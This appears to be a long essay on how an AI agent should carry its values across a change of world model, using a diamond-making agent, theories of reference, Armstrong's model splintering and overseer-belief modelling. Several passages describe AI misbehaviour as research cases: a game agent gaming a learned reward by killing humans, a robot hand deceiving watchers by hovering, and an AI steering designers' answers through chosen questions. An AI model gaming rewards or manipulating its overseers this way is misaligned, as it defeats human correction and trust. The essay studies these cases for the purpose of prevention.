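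These experiments concern thieves, cats, liquids and wildebeest, not "harm", "well-being" or "consent", which an agent serving people would have more reason to care about. Horgan and Timmons's argument about Moral Twin Earth depends on a prediction about such words, that people will hear a real disagreement when speakers on two planets use "right" for different properties. The Gödel experiments suggest that philosophers should test such a prediction before relying on it, since Kripke's judgement seemed just as obvious to nearly all of his colleagues.

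The dual character pattern may be especially important for words that carry a value. Someone can be a scientist by profession but, in another sense, not a true scientist, because she doesn't care whether her results are right. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe how philosophers have applied the idea to social identities, including gender, and to debates about how we should revise our concepts. An agent told to support scientists would have to know whether "scientists" meant people with the job or people who meet the ideal. Two people could disagree about this even if they agreed on who is employed as a scientist.

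A developer could give the same stories to a language model, but its answers would be harder to interpret than a student's. Its training text probably includes Kripke's story and decades of commentary, so it might repeat the standard verdict without using names that way elsewhere. A production test would be more informative. The developer could tell the model that a supplier's "diamonds" have always been moissanite, ask it to place the next order, and see which stone it requests. The developer would still need to vary the wording, as researchers should with people.

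Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how people apply a word, whereas the agent has to decide what to protect or produce. Someone may insist that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water and still drink it when thirsty. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue that philosophers should stop drawing substantial conclusions from theories of reference, because accommodating the variation in people's judgements undermines such arguments. An agent that went straight from "this is what 'diamond' refers to" to "this is what I should make" would be making the same kind of argument.

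## Whether the same referent means the same value

Suppose the diamond agent has traced its samples to the carbon lattice and identified that lattice in its new model as nuclei that share electrons. It now knows what "diamond" refers to, but it still needs a reason to want diamond.

For this step, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that an agent who learns that X consists of Y should by default feel about Y the way it felt about X, though other considerations can override this. Arbital compares the rule to "saving the phenomena", the requirement that a new scientific theory still predict familiar observations. Astronomers who placed the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Similarly, someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still do so after learning what heat is.

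### Warmth and moving particles

To explain the rule, Arbital gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People picture tiny balls colliding at great speed, which gives them no feeling of warmth. Some conclude that heat doesn't exist and that moving particles merely produce a false sensation of it.

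This conclusion combines the fact that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe with the value judgement that only basic heat would be worth having. No experiment supports that judgement. Human feelings attach to an innate picture of the world in which warmth has no parts, so it isn't surprising that they don't attach to a picture of particles. Arbital's advice is to imagine warmth whenever one imagines fast-moving particles. This isn't self-deception, because in our universe warmth consists of those particles.

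Arbital says it chose heat because the example is easy. We can see how jostling particles would melt an ice cube, much as we can see that a sock is made of woven threads. If the connection were too complicated to picture, the advice might feel arbitrary, though according to Arbital it would be just as sound. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) similarly criticizes discussions of such crises for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them. The heat example shows that carrying a value over can make sense, but it is weaker evidence about cases where nobody knows what the right result would look like.

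### Three agents and one appeal to intuition

Arbital distinguishes three agents that have learned the physics of heat:

- **The confused agent** still has feelings about warmth, but doesn't know how they apply to a world of particles. It wants to resolve the conflict.
- **The agent that dropped warmth** has no such feelings and doesn't want any.
- **The agent that kept warmth** feels about particle motion as it used to feel about heat.

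Only the confused agent has a reason to change. The other two are *reflectively consistent*, meaning that neither would change its values if it could. An argument for valuing warmth would affect the agent that stopped valuing it about as much as an argument for valuing paperclips would affect most people.

The confused agent can't use coherence to decide which of the two to become. Let V(*s*) be the value it gives to everything except warmth in state *s* of the new model, and W(*s*) the value of the particle motion that makes up warmth. The agent can resolve its confusion by adopting either V(*s*) or V(*s*) + W(*s*). Each assigns a number to every state, so each ranks all the agent's options consistently, which is all that the usual axioms of rational choice require.

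Arbital therefore appeals to the confused agent's intuition that it wouldn't be very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. But an agent that drops only warmth still has V, which is not zero everywhere. The appeal works better against the reason for dropping warmth, which is that warmth has parts. If that is why warmth doesn't matter, then friends and happiness don't matter either, and V soon disappears too. So the intuition counts against the principle that only basic things have value, but it doesn't show that the agent must keep valuing warmth if it has some other reason to lose interest in it.

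Wei Dai notes in *ontological crisis in humans*, however, that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they will accept a translation of their values only if it is principled enough. Because evolution put our world models together haphazardly, Dai suspects that no such translation may exist. He thinks nihilism deserves more serious consideration than it usually gets. One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than none, unless we insist that only one translation be possible. That is probably true, but having many equally good translations won't reassure someone who dislikes arbitrariness.

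Another test, from Arbital, is to ask what we would value if we had always known the truth and nobody had told us to be upset about it. Someone who grew up knowing what heat is would presumably still enjoy summer. The test is less convincing when upbringing itself could have produced the answer. Many people grow up knowing that pigs feel pain and eat pork without qualms, but this doesn't prove that the pain is unimportant.

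A wrong choice is riskier for an artificial agent than for a person. Somebody who becomes convinced that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings, and may later "snap out of it", as Arbital puts it. An agent that can edit its own code might delete the value, and would then have no wish to restore it. The diamond agent may not have feelings to consult. If so, its designers need to consult their own intuitions before the agent rewrites anything.

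### From a word to the world

Philosophers have separately questioned whether anything important follows from a theory of reference. Bishop and Stich's *The Flight to Reference* (1998) gives the example of a dispute over whether people have beliefs. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland hold that everyday psychology is radically false. If "belief" refers to whatever fits everyday psychology, it refers to nothing, so there are no beliefs. William Lycan grants that everyday psychology may contain large mistakes, but he favours a causal theory of reference and expects "belief" to refer to some information-bearing state in the head, in which case beliefs exist.

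Both arguments need the same extra premise:

*x* is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to *x*.

Bishop and Stich accept this premise as obvious, but they object that nobody has shown that any theory of reference satisfies it. The descriptive and causal theories connect "belief" to different things, so at most one of them can make the premise true, and perhaps neither does. If the premise is part of what we mean by reference, a philosopher must show that the relation his theory describes is reference. If it isn't, he needs another argument that the relation satisfies the premise. They raise the same problem for Philip Kitcher, who needs a principle connecting reference to truth before he can conclude that Priestley said true things about "dephlogisticated air".

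Kitcher suggested a defence based on the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, then inferred from the planet where to look and how bright it would be. Kitcher similarly inferred what scientists' words referred to from how they used them, then inferred from those referents which statements were true. Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers relied on extremely well-confirmed physics at both steps, and that no theory of reference has comparable support.

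We can set out the diamond agent's reasoning in the same way:

1. According to the chosen theory, "diamond" refers to this lattice.
2. Something is diamond if and only if "diamond" refers to it.
3. So this lattice is diamond.
4. The designers valued diamond.
5. So the agent should value this lattice.

Bishop and Stich's challenge is to show that the theory used in line 1 makes line 2 true. But even if it does, line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 only with something like Arbital's rule. The collector who wants stones that formed underground, for example, does not want a laboratory-grown diamond, and a better theory of reference would not change that.

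Mallon and colleagues attack line 1 because philosophers support their theories of reference with intuitions that vary from person to person. They consider how a philosopher might respond. One could give up on theories of reference, but would then have nothing to argue from. One could choose a theory for its attractive consequences, but the theory would then provide no independent support for them. Or one could say that each person's words refer in whatever way fits that person's intuitions.

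On this last view, which Mallon and colleagues call *referential pluralism*, one person can say that beliefs exist and another that they don't, and both can be right without contradicting each other, just as a caller in New York can say it is noon while a friend in Paris says it is not. Mallon and colleagues think the view leads to absurdity. We rarely know which intuitions about reference other people have, or even which we have ourselves, so we would have no idea when two people agree. Even if this is absurd as an account of conversation, an agent's designers face a version of the problem. Two of them could approve the instruction "make diamond" without noticing that they wanted different stones.

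### Replies, and choosing a concept for a purpose

Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that the experiments on Kripke's Gödel story don't really bear on the dispute between the descriptive and causal theories. They think other kinds of data can decide between the two. Andow, in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, argues that philosophers can go on using intuitions that vary without having to accept referential pluralism.

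Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, answers Bishop and Stich more directly. He argues that the relevant theories of reference already imply the premise they supposedly lack, so establishing such a theory also establishes the premise. He also claims that nobody ever made the bad arguments that Bishop and Stich attack. If he is right about the implication, the reasoning from line 1 to line 3 is valid, but the agent still has to establish that its theory of reference is true.

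Cohnitz also discusses an earlier worry of Stich's that matters more for values. Stich had asked people whether Democritus, when he spoke of atoms, was referring to the same things as modern science. He gave up after about a hundred responses because they agreed so little. Even if people had agreed, he thought, they would have settled by historical accident on one of many possible relations between words and things, so it was hard to see why anyone should care what a word refers to under that relation. John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that this argument proved too much, because it would also make it unimportant whether black holes exist.

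That is a good answer for physicists, who can look for black holes without a theory of reference. It is less helpful to an agent whose goal is stated only as a word. If one relation connects "diamond" to the carbon lattice and another connects it to clear, hard stones, the choice between them determines what the agent makes. Stich's question about why we should care is then reasonable, and the answer has to come from what the designers want.

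Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, accepts that such a choice needs a practical justification. He argues that most replies to Mallon and colleagues fail to show which theory of reference to use in a particular argument. Whether people have beliefs should not depend on what survey participants, or even experts, think about Gödel. Pinder turns to Rudolf Carnap's idea of *explication*, in which we replace an imprecise concept with a stipulated one better suited to a task. Because we stipulate the new concept, we can also stipulate how it gets its referent. For Carnap, a good replacement resembles the old concept, is precise, helps us state general truths and is simple.

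In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto because it had not cleared its orbit of debris. The designers of the diamond agent could similarly stipulate what "diamond" refers to in their instructions, and no survey of ordinary speakers could show that they were wrong. But they would need to replace Carnap's third criterion, which favors concepts that are useful for stating laws, because such a concept may be a poor guide to what anyone wants. If someone in 2005 had told an agent to photograph all nine planets, the new definition would not have been a good reason to skip Pluto.

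### Fires and chillies

Arbital's rule is simple as long as X is one kind of thing. Suppose people had valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper as the same warmth. By default, both physical kinds inherit the value. But people who learn how different the two are might change how they feel about one of them, and Arbital says the rescue then becomes more complicated.

Even the default doesn't settle how much fireplaces and chillies are worth relative to each other. The agent used to trade one for the other at a fixed rate because its old value treated both as amounts of one thing. Now that the agent knows they are two things, nothing in physics or chemistry supports that rate or any other. The agent can keep the old rate for lack of a better one, but it shouldn't use that rate to justify an extreme choice, such as leaving every house unheated and planting chillies everywhere.

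An agent that insisted on finding a single thing behind both kinds of heat might do worse. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, activates a receptor in nerve cells that also responds to high temperatures. The agent could decide that people had valued this receptor all along and start stimulating it directly, which would produce the sensation of warmth for people who wanted the world to be warm.

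### Persons and their parts

"Person" is harder still, because a person consists of many things and the rule doesn't specify which of them inherits the value. Every description in the table fits a typical adult.

| What a person turns out to be | Typical adult | Newborn | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that plans ahead and feels empathy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Something that uses language with nested clauses | Yes | No | No |
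| Something with a human brain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Something that can feel pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent could adopt any of these descriptions and claim to have followed the default. Most designers already counted newborns as persons, so they would reject the descriptions about planning and language. The remaining two differ on chimpanzees, so choosing between them also means deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

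The same choice comes up with ordinary moral problems. When a reader of Dai's essay asked for an example, the reply was the question of when a foetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether other animals can. These questions seem to have answers we could discover if "person" and "pain" are basic in our world model, but if the model describes neurons instead, somebody has to decide which neural activity counts as pain.

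### Values that grew out of a mistake

Sometimes carrying over the value would preserve an error. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to think that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. But an electrically charged house wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted a warm one. Arbital recommends "rewind and rescue", which means going back to the feeling people had before they adopted the false theory and attaching it to the true account of heat.

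In the serious case, someone believes that goodness is whatever God commands and then concludes that there is no God. She could despair, look for the most godlike thing available and obey that, or return to the feelings about right and wrong that her theory was meant to explain. Arbital presents the last option as the most appealing but concedes that each is consistent once adopted.

Rewinding is not always possible or necessary. Arbital imagines aliens who are born with the sense that whatever their all-knowing Hive Queen commands is right, so they have no earlier feeling to return to when they discover that she doesn't know everything. In another example, Alice believes in private property for reasons that involve no factual mistake, then learns that property consists of atoms. She can extend her theory to atoms, and may object if someone who claims to be helping her discards the theory.

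It is also hard to know how far to rewind. Arbital points out that babies aren't born believing in equal rights, and that Christian ideas about souls helped produce opposition to slavery. Someone who thinks those ideas are false and removes every value with a false belief in its history might remove opposition to slavery too. One proposal is to reject any rule whose results horrify us. But the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little we care about a glorious death in battle.

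An agent should therefore distinguish between how a value began and what supports it now. A couple may have bought a diamond ring because a jeweller falsely told them that the stone was rare. Ten years later, they value it because they have worn it all that time. Learning that the stone is not rare gives them no reason to throw the ring away, but it might stop them from buying another.

### Asking what made the object worth valuing

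An agent can ask which features of X made it valuable and look for those, instead of transferring the value to whatever X consists of. For example, an agent might value people and assume that each person is one continuous physical object. It then learns that bodies constantly replace their atoms, and that a machine might one day scan somebody and print a copy. It can ask why continuity mattered. One reason might be that someone who arranges lunch with a friend needs the person who turns up to remember the arrangement. If that was the reason, a copy with the friend's memories would do.

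This method gives an answer where the default has none, and by this method the collector should not buy laboratory-grown stones. It is also riskier, because people are often wrong about why they value things, and a list of features can leave out the thing itself. Most people would not accept an exact copy of their wedding ring, let alone a different spouse with better features. Choosing features comes close to adopting the role reading of a value, and an agent that may revise the list could choose features that are easy to supply. The default protects against this by requiring a reason before anything loses its value. An agent can reasonably start from the default and ask about features when the old object has split into several kinds or the reason for valuing it turns out to be false.

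### Whether anyone has come through such a crisis

Dai asks whether any humans have successfully navigated an ontological crisis. The AI Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* offers a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear case. Dai doubts that it qualifies, or at least that it is severe. In Dai's view, a world of gods, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" is much like the same world without the gods, and both are very unlike a world of particles.

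A reader of his essay objected that removing one item from a world model can change a great deal. Suppose a believer ranks actions first by how likely they are to displease God, and considers everything else only to break ties. Even a tiny difference in that probability outweighs any amount of human happiness, so she almost never needs the tie-breaker. When God disappears from her world model, every action ties on the first ranking, and she has to live by preferences she has hardly ever used. On this view, the severity of a crisis depends both on how different the two world models are and on how much of the agent's behaviour was based on the lost object.

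Another reader described two weeks of depression after ceasing to believe that the universe has a meaning. It ended when the reader came to think that people care about things simply because of how they are made, a view the reader grew to prefer to the earlier one. This is a single recollection, but it fits Arbital's account quite well, since the feelings survived the loss of the theory that was supposed to justify them. Some people respond to the idea that physical laws govern their choices by denying that they are wholly physical, while others revise what they mean by free will.

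These examples show that people can go on living and caring after such a change, but not that anyone has translated a whole set of values into the terms of physics, which is what Dai was asking about. Another of his readers added that learning that something isn't real is much harder than learning that it isn't fundamental. Arbital's rule applies when X turns out to consist of Y, so it can reassure someone who discovers that her sister consists of atoms, but not someone who discovers that she never had a sister.

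## Reaching a verdict when the criteria disagree

Before an agent can decide how much to value a successor, it has to know whether there is one. The causal, structural and descriptive criteria often agree about this. For the cases where they disagree, the agent needs a fixed procedure:

1. Collect candidates from each criterion separately: the causes of the samples, the counterparts under the structural map, and whatever best fits the old description.
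2. Run all three tests on every candidate, including those that a different criterion proposed.
3. Read the pattern of passes and failures.
4. Keep the value, divide it among several successors, drop it, or ask the designers.

The second step, testing each candidate by the other criteria, is necessary because every candidate passes the criterion used to find it. Moissanite, for example, becomes a candidate because it fits the description of diamond, and only the causal and structural tests can show that it is something else.

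### The five stones against the three criteria

The table lists the verdicts on the diamond agent's five test objects. To pass the causal test, an object must be of the same kind as the cause of the samples. To pass the structural test, it must take diamond's place in the relations of the old model. The descriptive test requires that at least three of the four old claims be true of the object, namely that it is clear, scratches glass, sparkles when cut, and is made of carbon.

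| Object | Causal | Structural | Descriptive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass | Keep |
| Carbon-13 diamond | Pass by default | Pass | Pass | Keep, and tell the designers |
| Carbonado | Pass | Pass | Fail | Keep |
| Silicon crystal | Fail | Pass on the lattice alone, fail on the whole model | Fail | Drop |
| Moissanite | Fail | Fail | Pass | Drop, unless the designers wanted the look |

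A majority vote would get all five right, but it would also make oxygen the successor of phlogiston, since oxygen helps cause combustion and takes phlogiston's place in the pattern of chemical reactions. Oxygen and carbonado both fail only the descriptive test, so the agent has to check which descriptive claims failed. Carbonado lacks only the expected appearance, whereas oxygen does not fit the central claim about phlogiston, that burning releases it.

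A candidate that passes only the structural test is probably a duplicate, as silicon is when the agent compares nothing beyond the lattice.

A candidate that passes only the descriptive test is probably an imitation, as moissanite is of diamond. The agent should check the recorded reason for the goal before it drops the candidate, in case an imitation would do.

The hard coating on the glass stones in an earlier example would pass only the causal test, though none of the five objects does. Passing it may be trivial, because almost everything has a cause. The agent should then ask whether the coating produces the scratches in the way diamond was supposed to.

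The two remaining mixed patterns suggest a fault in the agent's records or methods. If a stone in a distant mine passes the structural and descriptive tests but is unlike anything in the drawer, the drawer may hold the wrong samples. If the causal and descriptive tests select the same lattice but the structural map contains no counterpart for it, the search for a map may have stopped at a poor solution.

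Better tests remove some disagreements. For example, if the descriptive test requires carbon, carbonado passes and moissanite fails. Before weighing the criteria against each other, the agent should improve its tests in this way, using only records and settings from before the shift.

The agent should divide the value when the old term covered two things that the new model separates. De Blanc's agent, which wanted a region to have a certain temperature, might learn that a thermometer's reading and how hot a room feels can differ on a humid day. It would then track the two as separate successors to the old value. The agent should drop the value only if it has searched thoroughly and every candidate has failed. It should ask its designers when the pattern of disagreement depends on something they never decided, or when a mistake would do serious harm.

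### The costs of keeping and dropping

Suppose the tests leave the agent unsure about a single candidate, and let *p* be its credence that the valued object persists as that candidate. To illustrate the choice, let false persistence cost 30, false loss cost 70, and a correct decision cost nothing. The expected costs are then

keeping: 30(1 − *p*),

dropping: 70*p*.

Keeping the value has the lower expected loss when 30(1 − *p*) < 70*p*, that is, when *p* > 0.3. The agent should therefore keep a value even if its object has probably not persisted, as long as the probability that it has is above 30 per cent. In general, the threshold is the loss from false persistence divided by the sum of the two losses.

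At *p* = 0.5, keeping has an expected loss of 15 and dropping has an expected loss of 35. An answer from the overseers that was certain to be right would remove the loss of 15, so the agent should ask if asking carries a smaller loss than that. Such an answer is worth most at the threshold where keeping and dropping have equal expected losses, because there it saves 21.

Overseers can make mistakes, and the value of asking them falls quickly as they make more. When the agent's credence *p* is 0.5, an answer is worth 10 if overseers are right 90 per cent of the time, 5 at 80 per cent, and nothing at 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, a "no" lowers the agent's credence only to 0.3, where keeping and dropping have the same expected loss, so neither answer gives it a reason to change its decision.

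The credence and the penalties for error have to come from outside the calculation. The three tests use many of the same samples and records, so three passes are not three independent pieces of evidence, and no formula turns them into a credence. The penalties are even harder to set because they are amounts of value. A false loss has a penalty of 70 because diamond is worth having, but the agent is doing the calculation because its way of measuring diamond's worth no longer applies. The designers need to set the penalties before the shift, or state them in units both models can represent, such as hours of work.

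An agent that values only diamond loses nothing by its own standards from false persistence, because if diamond doesn't exist, nothing else matters to it. Its threshold therefore falls to zero, and it should pursue its candidate however unlikely the candidate is to be diamond. The loss of 30 for this mistake has to come from the designers, who want to use the planet for other things.

### When the features of a value come apart

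Stuart Armstrong has done the most sustained work on choosing among rival successors, a problem he calls *model splintering*. He was formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had moved to the company Aligned AI by the time of his interview in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes model splintering as a ubiquitous process in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. It defines *concept extrapolation* as the ability to extend a concept safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one.

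This covers much smaller changes than the discovery of the nucleus. In one of Armstrong's examples, a model that distinguishes gases by the volume their molecules occupy replaces one that treats all gases alike. Situations that used to count as the same, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions, now count as different.

*Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness, which it treats as a label for many features that usually occur together. An AI talks to people, who then click to say whether they are happy or disappointed, and it learns to value the happy clicks. Later it learns to detect smiles and finds that, in its training data, the people who smiled were almost always the ones who clicked "happy". This causes no problem while raising one raises the other. The reward splinters only when the two stop occurring together, for example because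 smiling people leave before the survey or bored people click at random. More learning can also reunite features. An AI told both to make people happy and to enforce the law might find that its programmers' approval explains both instructions.

To detect the problem, the AI considers every reward function *r* that could explain its training data. Each gets a weight *f*(*r*), which is higher the better *r* fits the data and the simpler it is. Let *m*(*r*) be the most of *r* that the AI could expect to achieve if it tried to maximise *r*. The degree of splintering is

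Σ *f*(*r*) · *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) · *r*).

The first term is the weighted total the AI would get if it could maximise each reward separately, and the second is the most it can get by maximising the mixture.

Suppose the diamond agent gives a weight of 0.5 each to two readings of its goal, "carbon lattice" and "brilliant stone". With the same effort it can make any one of these:

| Product | Value as carbon lattice | Value as brilliant stone | Average |
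|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of carbonado | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 units of moissanite | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 units of clear diamond | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent could achieve 100 on either reading alone but only 60 on the mixture, so the measure is 100 − 60 = 40. If the weights are credences that add up to 1, this is also what the agent would expect to gain by learning which reading is correct before it acts. The same formula gives 15 for the choice between keeping and dropping at *p* = 0.5.

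However, the weights in *Reward splintering for AI design* favour simple rewards and are not credences about what anybody meant. A very simple reward such as "whatever gets the button pressed" can therefore get a high weight even if nobody meant it.

Averaging works well in the table because a clear diamond satisfies both readings, but it works badly when the scores measure only resemblance. Suppose the agent can also make 100 units of a cloudy composite that scores 70 per cent as diamond and 70 per cent as brilliant. The average is 70, so the agent makes the composite, even though it is neither diamond nor brilliant and the designers wanted one or the other. A cautious agent that maximised the lower of the two scores would make the same choice.

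Caution can still help when one of the readings is plainly wrong. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends starting with a deliberately over-conservative rule, such as a smoothed version of the lowest score. *Value generalisation value correction* tests similar rules in a small computer game. Figures called humans enter on the left, and the true reward is the number who walk off on the right. The player can drill through obstacles or blow up the leading human, which kills those nearby and makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the score bar. An agent learned the reward from recordings of good play, but it had mostly learned to detect the yellow score bar getting longer. The face triggered the learned reward even more strongly, so the agent blew up one human after another.

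The agent found the mistake by comparing the high-scoring images in its training data with those it had produced itself. A classifier separated the two sets in its first pass through the data, though it took longer to tell the game's first ten levels from the next ten. The agent then learned a corrected reward, using its own high-scoring images as examples of low reward. Under this reward it drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy.

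The agent still couldn't be sure which reward was right. When it maximised the lower of the two rewards, it saved nearly all the humans. An equal mixture gave unstable results, because one reward favoured killing humans and the other favoured saving them. Giving the faulty reward double weight was disastrous.

The correction assumes that unfamiliar successes are failures. This was true in the game, but an agent that had seen only mined diamonds would also treat its first laboratory-grown stone as a failure and learn to avoid making more. *Value generalisation value correction* acknowledges that a difference from the training data might only mean that the agent has found a clever way to get more of the true reward. The game also had no ontology shift, since its images kept the same form throughout.

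Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, divides value generalisation into three parts: noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters to one's values, choosing which features to judge it by, and reaching and then criticising a decision. The paper is a research plan, and its methods have not yet been built. Armstrong also contrasts learning about the world with extending values. Scientists could discard vitalism when they no longer needed it, but an agent told to prevent suffering can't discard the concept of suffering and has to redefine it instead.

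This is a sensible default for suffering, but it would be too strong as a general rule. An agent that can never discard a valued concept can never conclude that the concept's object doesn't exist, so it would have to redefine "the missing sister" until someone fit the description.

### Asking the overseers

An agent that asks its designers what to do must first find them, and the change of world model may have affected its concept of a designer too. Arbital describes an AI that has stored the belief that programmers are made of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields. It suggests identifying the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code. But a hacker who altered the code also helped cause it, as did the people who wrote the compiler. The designers could instead specify a particular terminal, which the agent would recognise by its signals under any physics, though it would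 then take orders from whoever was using that terminal. The agent should use both methods, and check with the designers that it has identified them correctly before it reinterprets anything else.

Once it has found them, the agent can influence what they tell it. Consider two ways of asking about moissanite:

- "These stones look like diamond in a ring. Are they good enough?"
- "These imitations are not made of the carbon lattice in your samples. Are they what you wanted?"

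If the agent can predict that the designers would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, it can choose its goal by choosing which question to ask. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes this as an AI rigging its own learning process and getting humans to approve the result. It proposes that people label example questions as manipulative or honest, and that the AI prefer questions resembling the honest ones. But a powerful enough AI could also predict and influence the labels. The post concedes that people would then have nothing left to teach the AI, and that it would have to rely on its own judgement with an extra layer of caution.

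A simpler precaution is to have several people write versions of each question and to pick at random which one the designers see. The agent can then steer the answer much less, though it can still choose when to ask and what happens beforehand.

It is also unclear what counts as an honest briefing. The first part of *Value generalisation theory of change* considers the ideal of "uncoerced feedback" from a reliably informed human. A list of where future atoms are expected to be might be accurate but would mean nothing to the person, so the AI has to summarise. It must then judge whether to include, for instance, the suffering of insects. Coercion is just as hard to define. Threatening someone with a gun is clearly coercive, but we would want an AI to tell us "do this or your child dies" if that were true and there was no time to explain, provided the AI hadn't engineered the danger.

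The designers may also have no answer to report. *Beyond the human training distribution* discusses an AI in charge of a company that might create sentient teddies using human tissue. Most people have never thought about this, so they would judge it by analogy with servants, medical ethics or slippery slopes. They would be outside their own "moral training data", just as the AI is outside its own. Something similar may be true of the survey participants who agreed both that catoblepas were real and that they never existed.

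If rewording a question changes the designers' answers, they are probably making a decision. The agent should follow that decision, but record who made it and when, and not treat it as evidence of what "diamond" meant before. The value of 15 for an answer no longer applies, because it depended on there being a fact for the answer to reveal.

### Translating between human and machine ontologies

Even honest feedback can mislead an agent about what its overseers value, because overseers respond to what they believe they are seeing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. People watching the video thought the hand had grasped the ball, so they rewarded the hand. In another experiment, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent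 had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

Lang and Forré propose to model the overseer's beliefs and attach her feedback to what she believed had happened. They represent her ontology as a set of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Let R(*ω*) be how much she likes feature *ω*, λ(*ω*) how far the feature is really present, and ε(*ω*) how far she believes it is present. Then

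true value = Σ λ(*ω*) · R(*ω*),

feedback = Σ ε(*ω*) · R(*ω*).

An agent that knows ε can work backwards from her feedback to R, and then use λ to value what really happens.

Suppose the diamond agent's overseer cares about two features, the carbon lattice and clarity. If she gives a clear diamond 10 points, the agent learns only that the two features are worth 10 together. If she then gives 8 points to carbonado, which has the lattice but isn't clear, the lattice must be worth 8 and clarity 2. Moissanite, which is clear but lacks the carbon lattice, is therefore worth 2. She might also see a photograph of moissanite, mistake it for diamond and give it 10. An agent that knew about her mistake would credit those 10 points to diamond.

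The inference is complete only if her beliefs about what she sees vary enough to separate the features. For example, her ratings of stones with the same isotope mix can't show whether she cares about neutrons. The formula also adds up the values of the features, so it gives moissanite 2 points even if she has no use for a stone without the lattice.

Nobody has a list of the features in a person's ontology, so Lang and Forré prove a weaker result. A different set of features can stand in for hers if a linear map translates them into her features in a way that agrees with her beliefs about what she observes, and if the substitute model leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such features inside large AI models. Requiring a linear map helps, because an arbitrarily complicated map can match almost anything. But their proposal is preliminary and they have not tested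 it. It would also have to handle an overseer who learns about neutrons herself and acquires a feature that none of her past feedback covered.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that one agent can't hand another the whole set of things a concept covers. An agent that wants an avocado gives the other a small "seed" and relies on their shared world for the other to form the same concept from it. The drawer of samples and foils is such a seed. It can be small only because people and machines notice many of the same differences between things. Where their experience differs, as with a jeweller and a machine that weighs isotopes, they may form different concepts from the same seed.

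In *Constituting What Counts* (2026), people decide which enduring objects there are, and machines infer the processes those objects take part in. People decide on the objects because they are accountable and have a stake in the situation, not because machines are incapable of dividing up the world. The diamond agent's designers would therefore determine what counts as a diamond, and the agent would work out how diamonds form, wear and break.

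This arrangement would prevent the agent from quietly redefining its goal. But ontology shifts sometimes move things from one category to the other. Believers in caloric would have listed heat as an enduring substance, and physicists later found that it was a kind of motion. An agent that had to accept their list could not have reported the mistake. The agent should at least be able to report that something people listed as a substance seems to be a process, and then wait for them to revise the list.

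### Signs for an outside judge

An agent with a mistaken criterion will use the same criterion to check its results, so someone else has to check them too. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on ontological crises warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. A judge who compares the agent's behaviour before and after the change has a better chance of noticing it early.

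False persistence often makes a goal suspiciously easy to achieve. If the agent adopts a new world model and reports three times as much diamond that week with the same equipment, the judge should examine some of the stones. Armstrong similarly suggests that an interpretation of a goal may be a faulty proxy if it suddenly becomes very easy to maximise. The judge can also mix new stones with old ones, as the classifier did with images from the game, and check whether anyone can tell them apart. Neither sign is conclusive, because the new model may have taught the agent a better way to make real diamonds.

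The designers can test the agent's criterion by including decoys before the shift. These are value terms known to refer to nothing, such as an invented mineral or a sister who never existed. If the agent later finds a successor for every decoy, its criterion is too tolerant, and its report that diamond has survived is weak evidence that it has.

False loss shows in how the agent treats the original samples. It stops guarding them or gives them up for almost nothing, even though they still scratch glass and a gemmologist still identifies them as diamond. The judge should ask what has changed. "They contain protons" is a poor answer, because everything else the agent values contains protons too. Another warning sign is devoting heavy resources to remote possibilities, such as a search for indivisible carbon atoms. A third is the agent claiming to have found no successor to diamond when its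 model accurately predicts which stones jewellers will call diamonds. Something in that model tracks the stones, and the agent has failed to find it.

The judge also needs to know why the designers wanted the object, since a switch to boron nitride would suit the machinist but not the collector. If nobody recorded the reason, the judge can have the agent deliver a few pieces of the new material and see whether the designers send them back.
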